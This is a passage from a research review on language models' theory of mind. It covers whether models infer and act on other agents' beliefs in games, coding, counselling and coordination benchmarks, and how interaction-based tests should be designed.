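| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

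The guided prompt improved the solutions in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject. In the other two, Claude's score on personal preferences fell by about four points, and Qwen3.5-9B's score on software hardly changed. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, raised its average to only 26.0, so the gain did not come from longer reasoning alone.

It is less clear that the models had already inferred the beliefs and were failing to use them. GPT-5.6 Sol also described the user's beliefs better in the guided condition, where its belief score rose from 45.6 to 54.6, so part of the better help may come from better inference. The prompt is also a hint that something about the user's beliefs matters, and in BASIS the user is always mistaken. BASIS has no tasks in which the programmer is right and reinstalling the package is the solution, so an assistant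 that doubted every request would not be penalized.

Ruan and colleagues also gave the models the beliefs directly. Correct descriptions of the user generally improved the solutions, while descriptions taken from other tasks lowered the average score of every model tested. This suggests the improvement didn't come only from a reminder to think about the user, since a wrong description should then have helped too.

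More evidence made the largest difference. With ten turns of conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions improved by another 31 points, more than twice the gain from the guided prompt. Some of this gain is unrelated to theory of mind, because the conversation contains clues to what is wrong as well as to what the user thinks. Still, for most of these models, missing evidence limited the quality of help more than failing to connect belief and action did.

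The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, which is also one of the models in the table. Its solution scores agreed with human scores for 83% of 300 sampled answers, so the overall pattern is probably sound even if some individual scores are wrong.

### An opponent whose beliefs are known exactly

Nobody can look up exactly what a human partner believes, so *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used computer opponents whose beliefs are numbers in a program. A match is 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with two places. In each round, the hider and the seeker choose a place at the same time. If they choose the same place, the seeker wins a point and the hider loses one. Otherwise, the hider wins a point and the seeker loses one.

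The most sophisticated opponent used in training, called ToM2, models how the other player learns and chooses. In every round, the opponent has a belief *b*, the probability that the model will choose place 1, and uses it to calculate *q*, the probability that the opponent itself will choose place 1. If the model is hiding and *b* is 0.6, the opponent will probably look in place 1, so the model should hide in the other place.

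The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves. As seeker against ToM2, it lost an average of 13.5 points per match before fine-tuning and won 2.3 afterwards. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. Random play would average zero, so before fine-tuning the model was playing predictably enough for the opponent to exploit it. Fine-tuning brought it roughly to break-even, which a player can reach without knowing anything about the opponent.

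To test whether a trained model had more accurate beliefs about its opponent, the researchers asked it to report *b*. They used a second version of the model, which had been trained to write out its prediction and best move before choosing and had also improved against ToM2. The mean squared difference between the reported and true probabilities was 0.0161, compared with 0.0105 for always answering 50%. Further training that included the correct beliefs reduced the error only to about 0.015.

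The constant answer is hard to beat because these opponents were rarely sure of anything. Its error of 0.0105 means that the true belief was typically about 10 percentage points from 50%, while the model's reports were typically off by about 13 points. The comparison rests on six short matches and comes without a margin of error. It gives no sign that the model had learned to track beliefs, but it is too small to show that the model knew nothing about them.

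Xie and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 54 recorded decisions, supplying a value of *b* each time:

| Belief supplied to GPT-5.4 | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 36 of 54 (66.7%) |
| The opponent's true belief | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

Both conditions put a belief in the prompt, so a reminder that beliefs matter cannot explain the improvement. True beliefs also led to clearly better choices than beliefs taken from other matches. GPT-5.4 was therefore good at using a correct belief but much worse at inferring one. In a separate set of 24 matches, its estimates of *b* again had a larger error than a constant guess of 50%.

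GPT-5.4 could do the necessary calculation: given the opponent's exact rules, it worked out *q* to within 0.001 for 52 of 54 decisions. But it could not tell what kind of opponent it faced from the earlier rounds, of which there were at most nine. Those rounds did contain useful information, because a small model trained on such games predicted the opponent with about a third of GPT-5.4's error. Unlike GPT-5.4, however, that model had seen many opponents of this kind.

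The 54 decisions come from only six matches, and decisions within a match resemble each other. Using the belief was also about as easy as possible, because there are only two moves and the right one depends only on whether *b* is above 50%.

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B often failed even to choose the best reply to its own prediction. In one set of games, it wrote down a prediction of its opponent's choice and then what it took to be the best reply. Its reply was correct for its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. It seems to have preferred the place it predicted its opponent would *not* choose, in both roles. Training can correct this without improving the predictions. After one run of reinforcement learning, over 99% of the replies were consistent with the predictions, but the predictions were worse than a constant guess.

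### A correct belief that comes too late

When a task takes longer, an agent can update its belief about a partner and still carry on with a plan that it made earlier. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, measured this in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver meals together. If the partner switches from chopping to washing up, the agent should stop washing up and do something else. Their belief-action gap rate is

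gap rate = decisions with a correct belief and an unsuitable job / all decisions with a correct belief

where the belief is about which job the partner is doing, and people decided beforehand which jobs go well together.

Two agents that both used GPT-4o as the planner identified the partner's job about equally well in the open kitchen (79% and 78% of the time), but their gap rates were 0.20 and 0.41. The better agent has a small statistical program that watches the partner and interrupts GPT-4o's current job when the partner does something unexpected. With one group of partners, the average score was 1,080 when the planner got no information from the program, 1,190 when the program's estimate only appeared in the prompt, 1,405 when the program only triggered interruptions, and 1,533 when it did both. Scores varied a lot between games, with standard deviations above 400, and the four versions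 ranked differently in some other settings.

In this game, much of the loss occurred because GPT-4o could not act on a belief while it was carrying out a job and nobody was asking it for a decision. An assistant that checks what Tom knows only once, at the start of the day, would have the same problem.

Asking a model to predict its partner more often is not a reliable remedy. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, had two agents tidy simulated homes together without sending each other messages. They varied three things across 1,000 tasks and four models:

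- When an agent could see what its partner was doing in the same room, all four models wasted less effort. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of unnecessary actions fell from 38% to 28%.
- When agents in the same room shared what they knew about objects, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek finished about a quarter sooner, with almost the same success rate.
- When each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

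The researchers suspect that an agent skipped jobs because it wrongly expected its partner to do them. Predicting first had helped GPT-4 against Akata and colleagues' alternating partner, whose next move was easy to predict. In the simulated homes, the predictions were often wrong, so acting on them could do harm. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the drop appeared in nearly all of them.

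A model that does better when given beliefs has not necessarily used them. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine agents played Werewolf, in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them. A program estimated each player's role and gave the estimates to the agents. In 200 pairs of games, the villagers' side won 39.0% of the time with the estimates and 20.5% without. Yet only about 21% of the agents' actions matched what the estimates suggested, and the villagers' side benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the villagers' side did. The researchers say they cannot explain the improvement. Had they not checked individual actions, the experiment would have looked like clear evidence that agents benefit from knowing each player's likely role.

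### Why the weak step differs

Applying the calculation from the start of this section to the supplied-belief experiments gives very different answers:

| Model and task | Without true beliefs | With true beliefs | Gain | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best move in hide-and-seek | 66.7% | 96.3% | 29.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where would they go? | 86.2% | 100% | 13.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, cheapest schedule | 69.3% | 84.5% | 15.2 | 15.5 |
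| Qwen3.5-27B, household tasks | 55.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, household tasks | 12.5% | 20.0% | 7.5 | 80.0 |

Most of the difference in the last column comes from how much work remains once the belief is known. In hide-and-seek, the model only has to choose between two places, and in the household question it only has to read off an answer. A schedule requires a search through many combinations, and a household task requires a series of sensible assignments. A model that fails at the schedule or the household task may have no trouble with beliefs. To show that beliefs are the problem, researchers would have to give the model an equally long task in which everyone knows everything, as Juneja and colleagues do when they check EnactToM's tasks with all secrets revealed.

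Beliefs also differ in how hard they are to infer. The neighbour in SimpleToM can't see into a closed toolbox, and models almost always say so, so they can do badly only at using that belief. The opponent in hide-and-seek changes its mind every round according to a hidden rule, which makes its beliefs harder to infer. The results are therefore compatible, even though the weak step is inference in hide-and-seek and use in SimpleToM.

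The gain column can also mislead. Gemini gained 13.8 points when it was given the beliefs, but in 26 of the 30 cases it had got wrong, it had stated all the beliefs correctly in a separate answer. Nearly all of its gain came from being given beliefs it could already infer, yet the calculation alone would count this as a failure to infer. To distinguish a failure to infer beliefs from a failure to use them, researchers need to both ask for the belief and supply it on the same items. Comparing a true belief with the model's own estimate, as Xie and colleagues did, is better still.

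### Is the belief there but not connected to the action?

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three reasons why a model might state beliefs correctly but not act on them. Two match Saxena and colleagues' hypotheses of missing capacity and unused competence. The third is that the model represents the belief internally, but this representation is not connected to the part of the computation that selects actions. Prompts and supplied beliefs cannot test for a missing connection, because they change what the model reads and do not show what it already represented.

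Researchers have evidence that models represent other people's beliefs. According to the textbook, a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues used probes, simple programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. In two models with 7 billion parameters, the probes could read both what a character believed and what was actually true. Changing the activity along the directions the probes found also changed the models' answers. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) used a related method to raise the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on BigToM's belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. In these experiments, as in Sahin and colleagues' work on attention heads, the model answered questions about a story. The experiments show that the represented beliefs affect a model's *answers* about someone else.

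The closest evidence about a model's own actions comes from a task without a partner. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key, even in situations they had not been trained on. The model still made poor moves, and in three cases it walked into a wall after correctly saying, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked.

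The researchers estimated from the model's choices how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move according to its own beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before moving. The probes found its location less accurately after the reasoning than before it, so its beliefs had not become clearer. Reasoning seems instead to have helped the model act on them.

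Okcu and colleagues also replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, and its move followed the new text. Changing the model's internal activity gave them only limited control over the move. This is consistent with a belief that is present but poorly connected to action. But a probe can also find information where the network doesn't use it, and changing the activity there would do little even if the belief were well connected to action elsewhere.

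*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result. Inserting the internal representation of a belief the model had not adopted, while it was generating its answer, pushed it towards the corresponding action significantly more than half the time. At least some represented beliefs therefore influence what a model chooses, though these were the model's own beliefs and not its representations of someone else's.

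The textbook describes the experiment that would settle this question for theory of mind. While a model plays a game, researchers would change its representation of what its partner believes, without asking it about beliefs, and see whether its next move changes. The textbook suggests using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. According to the textbook, no one is known to have run this experiment.

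With Priya's assistant, the experiment would start with a case where Tom has read the notice and the assistant leaves out the new time because he doesn't need it. The researchers would then change the assistant's internal activity so that it represents Tom as still expecting three o'clock. If the message now included the new time, the belief would be connected to the action. If the assistant answered "no" when asked whether Tom knew the new time, but its message stayed the same, that would be the best evidence so far for a missing connection. The researchers would also need to test random changes of the same size and check that they had not altered the assistant's own representation of the meeting time.

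## Do higher theory-of-mind scores help the people who use a model?

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four methods for raising theory-of-mind scores and tested them in conversations. None of the methods made the models significantly better at helping with mathematics, coding or editing. Some raised the scores for emotional support, but people who compared the replies had no shared preference for the modified models.

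### Turning story methods into conversation methods

Two of the methods are prompts: Foresee and Reflect, from Thinking for Doing, and the perspective-taking prompt SimToM. The other two train the model, one by supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM's stories and the other by Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues wanted to test the model's own ability, so they left out methods that attach a separate program to it.

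All four methods were designed for questions about story characters, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to be about the user. The new Foresee and Reflect prompt has the model work out what the user is trying to achieve, what they might ask next and what extra information would help, then include that information in its answer. The perspective-taking prompt has the model estimate how much the user knows about the subject, why they are asking and what they are missing.

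Gong and colleagues changed the training material much less, replacing the main character's name with "I" and keeping the stories and questions. In one example, "I" and Liam are in a hotel lobby with a silver letter opener, and the model has to say in which room "I" thinks Liam will look for it. This teaches a model to answer questions about a first-person story, but gives it no practice in finding out what a user wants or deciding what to tell them.

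Even the new prompts might not have helped Priya's assistant, because they are about what the user knows, and Tom, who didn't know the new time, wasn't the user.

Gong and colleagues applied the methods to two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B. They could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o, which left seven modified models. They then tested whether the methods still worked on first-person versions of Hi-ToM and ToMi. Most of the reported gains were small, and on ToMi the perspective-taking prompt slightly lowered both models' scores. Only reinforcement learning made a large difference, raising Llama's ToMi score from 60.5% to 80.6%.

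### Nine tasks with a simulated user

The researchers divided their nine tasks into two kinds, following a distinction the psychologist Robert Bales drew in 1950 between the practical and emotional sides of group discussions. In goal-oriented tasks, the user wants a result that can be checked, while in experience-oriented tasks they want something like support or understanding.

Seven tasks were goal-oriented. In five of them, the user tried to answer a multiple-choice question by talking to the model. The 396 questions come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) and cover physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics. The other two tasks, writing code and editing documents, had 100 items each and come from *CollabLLM* (2025), which trains models on simulations of how a conversation might continue.

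The two experience-oriented tasks use 300 conversations each from Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC), a 2021 dataset, and the counselling dataset from *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Gong and colleagues scored both tasks from 1 to 10 on Xu and colleagues' seven measures, which include listening, empathy, safety and ethics.

A language model played the user in all nine tasks, and a language model also judged the counselling. Gong and colleagues name neither model. Xu and colleagues originally used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges.

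The table shows how much each method changed the scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in a conversation score.

| Model and method | Hi-ToM, first person | ChatBench | MentalChat16K, overall | MentalChat16K, ethics | ESC, overall | ESC, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4o, unmodified* | 49.0% | 83.18% | 7.37 | 6.24 | 7.36 | 6.11 |
| Foresee and Reflect | +1.7 | +0.25 | +0.21\* | +0.18\* | +0.18\* | +0.21\* |
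| Perspective-taking | +2.3 | −0.55 | +0.21\* | +0.04 | +0.06\* | +0.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +3.0 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.23\* | +0.11\* | +0.14\* |
| *Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified* | 33.5% | 71.38% | 7.37 | 5.85 | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Foresee and Reflect | +5.3 | −0.40 | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.05 | +0.14\* |
| Perspective-taking | +4.0 | −1.53 | +0.12\* | −0.05 | +0.08\* | +0.16\* |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.6 | −1.76 | −0.01 | −0.27\* | −0.06\* | −0.16\* |
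| Reinforcement learning | – | −0.57 | +0.01 | −0.35\* | −0.06\* | −0.40\* |

No method significantly improved any goal-oriented task. The only significant change was a 6.6-point drop in fine-tuned Llama's physics accuracy. Gong and colleagues compared seven modified models in five ChatBench subjects and tested separately for gains and losses, so chance alone could easily have produced one significant result. The clearest sign of improvement was on the moral questions, where GPT-4o gained 2.6 to 4.3 points with all three methods. But there are only 84 of these questions, and Llama showed no such pattern.

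In counselling, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58. Its largest gains were in listening (from 6.77 to 7.26) and empathy (from 6.52 to 6.91), both with the perspective-taking prompt. These gains may not have come from thinking about the user. The Foresee and Reflect prompt also includes an instruction to be engaging and supportive, which a judge could reward in any reply. But the perspective-taking prompt did equally well with no instruction about tone, so tone can't be the whole explanation. A comparison with a simple instruction to give a kind and thorough answer would have helped identify the cause.

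Llama's scores for ethics and for taking a holistic approach fell significantly on both datasets after either kind of training. Its safety score fell significantly on ESC but not on MentalChat16K. The largest fall in ethics came with reinforcement learning, which had also produced by far the largest benchmark gain. Training on narrow material may have weakened what Llama had learned earlier about giving careful advice. Lu and colleagues had seen similar damage to their models' mathematical ability, though only from supervised fine-tuning.

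### Could people tell the difference?

Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people, but only for the emotional-support tasks. They considered simulated users reliable enough for the goal-oriented tasks. That seems optimistic, since the best simulated user that Chang and colleagues built had a correlation of only about 0.64 with real users in how often they got a question right. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.77, but between people's ratings of assistants and the ratings given by simulated users with detailed profiles.

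Each participant chose one of six problems, such as poor sleep, a job crisis or a breakup, and wrote to the models about it in three rounds. Half saw replies from the four versions of GPT-4o and half from the five versions of Llama, in random order and without labels. They ranked the replies in each round, and the conversation continued from the reply they ranked first.

| Version | GPT-4o, average rank | GPT-4o, ranked first | Llama, average rank | Llama, ranked first |
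|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 2.43 | 26.5% | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| Foresee and Reflect | 2.48 | 29.1% | 2.97 | 23.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.56 | 22.5% | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – | 3.08 | 11.3% |
| Unmodified | 2.53 | 21.9% | 3.09 | 19.2% |
| *Expected from random ranking* | 2.50 | 25.0% | 3.00 | 20.0% |

Gong and colleagues measured how much people agreed in their rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone puts the versions in the same order and 0 if every version has the same average rank. W was 0.0152 for GPT-4o and 0.00394 for Llama, so there was almost no agreement. Random rankings would show at least this much agreement 52% of the time for GPT-4o and 94% of the time for Llama.

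W can be this low because people hardly notice a difference, or because they notice it and want different things. The participants' comments suggest the second reason played a part. Some liked a reply that acknowledged their feelings before giving advice, while others found this long-winded and wanted a short list of things to do. Several complained that the models offered solutions without asking questions first, or repeated advice they had already tried. Some thought it excessive to recommend a crisis line to someone who had only mentioned feeling down.

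These users are complaining that the models failed to work out what a particular user knows and wants. A model that could do this would presumably please both kinds of user, and both would then rank it first. So the study is better evidence that the four methods did not give the models this skill than that the skill would be useless.

The design also made some benefits hard to detect, such as those from a model gradually building up a better understanding of the user. Every round continued from the reply ranked first, so nobody had a whole conversation with one version.

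The study had 50 people in each group, enough to detect a W of 0.10. In the GPT-4o group, if one method stood out by that much, its average rank would be about 1.9, against 2.7 for each of the others, which would be a clear preference. The study could have missed a weaker preference, so it doesn't show that the methods made no difference to people.

### Was there anything for theory of mind to do?

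Theory of mind may help a model answer real users, who often don't type out the whole question. It probably adds less when a complete question has the same answer whoever asks it, such as one about rounding numbers. This is especially true of elementary mathematics, where unmodified GPT-4o already scored 93%.

Chang and colleagues had people answer their questions with help from the same two models. They examined over 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly when given the full text. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In most of them, the user's first message did not closely copy the question, and it often left out something essential that a model could have asked for if it had detected the omission.

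Gong and colleagues' simulated users also left out information. One wrote only that they had slapped a bug off. This looks like a fragment of one of the moral questions, which ask whether someone has done something wrong. Unmodified GPT-4o offered to answer any questions about bugs. The modified versions guessed more actively at what the user might need, suggesting checking for bites, cleaning up or installing insect screens. None of them asked whether the user wanted a moral judgement. The methods led to more guesses about the user's intention, but not to the right one.

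The choice of statistical tests also made gains harder to detect on goal-oriented tasks than in counselling. Gong and colleagues compared two models' scores on each counselling conversation, but for the goal-oriented tasks they used tests that treat the two sets of results as unrelated, although the models had worked on the same items. Such tests are less sensitive because differences in difficulty between items hide small differences between models. With 100 coding tasks, a method would have needed to gain roughly ten percentage points to reach significance.

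The gains on the theory-of-mind benchmarks were small, and even large differences between models can shrink when people use the models. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. If the same holds for theory of mind, a two-point rise on Hi-ToM is unlikely to be noticeable in conversation.

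Larger benchmark gains did not bring larger benefits. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's ToMi score by 20 points but left its counselling score almost unchanged. The perspective-taking prompt lowered both models' ToMi scores, yet each model had its best or joint-best MentalChat16K result with it. Unmodified GPT-4o scored 14 points higher than unmodified Llama on ToMi, but the two had the same overall score on MentalChat16K. Seven modified models are too few for a firm conclusion, but in this study a ToMi score was a poor guide to how well a model supported its users.

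Both base models date from 2024 and were among the models that often failed to use beliefs they could state in SimpleToM's stories. Newer models might benefit more from such prompts, or less if they already consider the user without being told.

### A coding agent with a model of its user

Gong and colleagues tested whether general methods helped in unrelated tasks. Other researchers have instead built systems with a component that estimates what the user or partner wants. They report larger benefits, but it is harder to tell what caused them.

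In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. If a developer requests a program that collects data from websites, the coding agent can query the second agent about which software library this developer prefers. The second agent keeps full records of earlier sessions, an analysis of each one and an overall profile of the developer, which it updates after every session.

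To test the system, the researchers took 500 real software problems and made their descriptions vague. GPT-5 played the developer, using one of 15 profiles based on sessions with real developers. It knew the full problem but answered questions only as its profile allowed. Some simulated developers answered only the first of several questions, and some refused to answer any once the work had started. The agents had access to 20 earlier sessions with the same developer. A solution counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

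With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the second agent raised the share of solved problems from 18.1% to 59.7%. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 13.5% and 57.4%.) On another benchmark, which has vague instructions but no earlier sessions, the share rose from 51.9% to 63.4%. GPT-5, still playing the developer, also gave higher satisfaction ratings, 3.62 out of 5 compared with 2.57.

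Much of what the profiles contain, such as how a developer names branches or writes comments, does not affect whether code passes its tests. The system probably gained because an agent that knows when and how a developer will answer questions can find out what the problem is. If so, modelling the user does help, though the benefit depends on simulated developers who are stricter than many real ones.

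Memory alone does not explain the improvement. Zhou and colleagues also tested a coding agent that could search the earlier sessions. It did worse than the pair of agents with each of the three coding models they tried. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved fewer problems than an agent with no access to the sessions (14.4% against 18.7%). In a smaller trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a single agent that both wrote the code and modeled the user solved about 27%.

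Extra computation is harder to rule out. The second agent reads the current session and gives advice, and its instructions include a special case for analysing reports of software problems, which make up the benchmark. Some of its advice may therefore have been about the code. The comparisons don't include a second agent that gives advice without modelling the user, or one that works from another developer's profile. But with GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, as the second agent, the system solved 38.0% of a sample of 100 problems. GPT-5 nano added only about two cents to a session that otherwise cost $1.08, so this result didn't require much extra computation.

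Zhou and colleagues then had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% with changes. The study had no comparison group, and most developers would welcome a suggestion such as adding a test for a new function, whatever their profile. The researchers make no claim about productivity.

### Training a model to think about its partner

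In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained small models for conversations in SOTOPIA, where each of two agents has a private goal. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. One wants to share it and the other wants to keep it.

To create training examples, the model wrote two guesses about what the agents were thinking and feeling, then two possible remarks for each guess. The researchers simulated up to four further turns after each remark and had a Gemini model score how well both agents achieved their goals. They then fine-tuned the model on the guesses and remarks that led to the best scores.

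They also trained a version on the successful remarks alone. It had the same kind of practice but did not learn to write down anyone's mental state, so comparing it with the full version helps to separate the two effects. The table gives the average goal scores out of 10, judged by GPT-5-mini, for 450 conversations and for a separate run of 70 conversations based on hard scenarios:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, all | Llama-3.1-8B, hard | Qwen2.5-7B, all | Qwen2.5-7B, hard |
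|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.11 | 4.22 | 7.26 | 5.26 |
| Prompted to write mental states first | 6.67 | 4.80 | 7.30 | 5.86 |
| Trained on remarks only | 6.88 | 4.85 | 7.43 | 5.70 |
| Trained on mental states only | 6.46 | 5.06 | 7.46 | 6.30 |
| Trained on both | 7.48 | 5.68 | 7.67 | 6.32 |

Llama-3.1-8B, which gained so little from training in Gong and colleagues' study, improved here by 1.37 points across all conversations. Training on remarks alone produced 0.77 points, or 56% of that gain, so just over half may have come from practice at this kind of conversation. On the hard scenarios, training on remarks alone produced 43% of the gain.

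The rest of the gain came with the mental states, but it may not have come from understanding the partner. About a fifth of the mental states that the trained Qwen models wrote were about the agent itself, and these could have served as a plan. YS and colleagues had controlled for this by having GPT-4o keep a record of its own plans, but Hwang and colleagues had no such control. The fully trained models also wrote about a fifth more text than those trained on remarks only. Hwang and colleagues selected the guesses about the partner that led to good results, without checking whether they were correct.

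In these tests, both agents were copies of the same model, so each trained agent had a trained partner. The researchers also paired trained models with untrained partners of different sizes on the hard scenarios. Compared with only prompting Qwen2.5-7B to write mental states, training raised the model's own goal score from 3.84 to 4.39 with the smallest partner, but made almost no difference with a partner of its own size (4.35 and 4.34). No people took part in the conversations, so the benefit for users remains untested.

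### A robot that infers its partner's goal

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested their system with only five people. A person and a robot took turns placing coloured pieces to build a structure. Each knew only how the structure should look from their own side, so they had to take the other's view into account to finish it.

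The robot considered four possible target views for the person. For each one, GPT-5.4 nano predicted what someone with that target would do, then compared the prediction with what the person had done so far. The robot used the resulting probabilities to choose its next move and to talk to the person. In a second condition, the robot planned and talked in the same way but without estimating the person's target. In a third, it followed a policy that two programs had learned by practising with each other.

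| Robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards | Participants who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Learned policy | 10.2 | 57.1 | 1 of 5 |

Average trust before the experiment was 68.6, so most of the increase also occurred without goal inference. The large difference from the learned policy therefore provides little evidence about theory of mind.

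The relevant comparison is between the first two robots, with totals of 26 and 32 steps. Mangalindan and colleagues assigned the target views at random, so with five participants one robot could easily have had the easier ones. The robot's average confidence in the correct view rose from an initial 25%, but the robot updated its estimate only twice in a typical task.

The robot without goal inference also lacked the extra predictions and comparisons that the inference involves, so the pilot can't separate the value of knowing the person's goal from the value of more computation. The researchers could separate them by giving the robot an estimate made for a different person's target view, so that it has the same amount of text but the wrong belief about its partner.

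## How should an interaction-based test be designed?

An interaction-based test lets the model's actions change what happens next, and scores the outcome. Its designer must choose a task, a partner and a measure of success, then add enough controls to explain the result. Each choice involves a trade-off, usually between realism and knowing exactly what went wrong.

### Does the task reward adapting to the partner?

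A model can show that it adapts to its partner only if different partners call for different actions. To measure how much they do, Riemer and colleagues propose drawing two partners at random from those in the test and using the best strategy against the first to play the second. The measure is the average regret per round over all such draws.

Take Rock, Paper, Scissors with three partners, each of whom always makes the same move. The best response to Rock is Paper, which does as follows against each of them:

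| Actual partner | Paper earns | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Always Paper | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Always Scissors | −1 | +1 | 2 |

The average is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.0, and the best responses to the other two partners give the same result. The Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed partners scores 0, since defecting is always best.

The measure is in points, so it can't be compared directly between games with different payoff ranges. With two fixed partners, the Battle of the Sexes scores (0 + 7 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 4.25, on payoffs that run from 0 to 10. Dividing by the payoff range gives 0.43 for the Battle of the Sexes and 0.5 for Rock, Paper, Scissors.

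A high value also doesn't guarantee that a model needs to adapt. Suppose Priya's assistant earns 10 points if Tom arrives on time and loses 2 for including the new time in its message, because longer messages waste people's time. Tom has read the notice in half of the episodes. Leaving the time out when he hasn't read it gives a regret of 8, and including it when he has gives a regret of 2, so the measure is (0 + 8 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 2.5. Yet an assistant that always includes the time has an average regret of only 1. Designers should also calculate the regret of the best fixed policy and require models to beat it. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, no fixed policy has an average regret below 1.0.

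Riemer and colleagues expect four existing games to score highly on their measure and describe how to test prediction and action separately in each, with action scored by the team's result.

| Game | What players do | Prediction to test | What good play also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Play cards they can't see, using hints from others who can | What the player's own cards are, given the others' moves | Choosing which card to play and when |
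| Codenames | Find their team's words on a board from one-word clues | Which words the clue-giver means | Holding back risky guesses that could help the other team |
| Taboo | Get a partner to say a word without using banned words | How strongly this partner associates certain words | Finding a clue that works despite the ban |
| Wavelength | Use a clue to find a hidden point on a scale, such as cold to hot | What this partner associates with the clue | Allowing for how the partner uses the scale |

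These games are closer to ordinary cooperation than Rock, Paper, Scissors is, but their results are harder to interpret. A good vocabulary helps in three of the games, regardless of what the player understands about other people. A model paired with a copy of itself could also do well at Taboo by assuming that its partner shares its associations.

### Who should the partner be?

A scripted partner is cheap and behaves the same way every time, so researchers can calculate regret exactly. But a script has only habits, not beliefs, and a learner without beliefs can beat a fixed script. Some algorithmic partners, such as Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek opponents, have beliefs that researchers can look up, but they may still be poor substitutes for people. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 rarely persuaded a program whose beliefs it had to discover, but it often persuaded people.

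The tested model's partner can be another language model, which allows an open conversation. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the platform that many later social tests use. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. How much the characters know about each other depends on their relationship. Friends see each other's full profiles except for secrets, while strangers see nothing. The characters take turns to speak, gesture or act until one leaves or they reach 20 turns. Each of the 90 scenarios has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks.

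A judge, originally GPT-4, scores each character on seven dimensions. It scores reaching the goal, being believable and gaining knowledge from 0 to 10, the relationship and material benefits from −5 to 5, and keeping secrets and following social rules from −10 to 0. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up on training agents, gives the overall score as the average of the seven. A perfect character would therefore get 40 / 7 ≈ 5.7, and going from complete failure to complete success at the goal adds only 1.4 points.

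On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 reached its goals less often than people did. Because the goals are private, working out what its partner wants can help a model succeed. But the score doesn't show whether the model did so, since a seller who refuses to go below $90 may also succeed.

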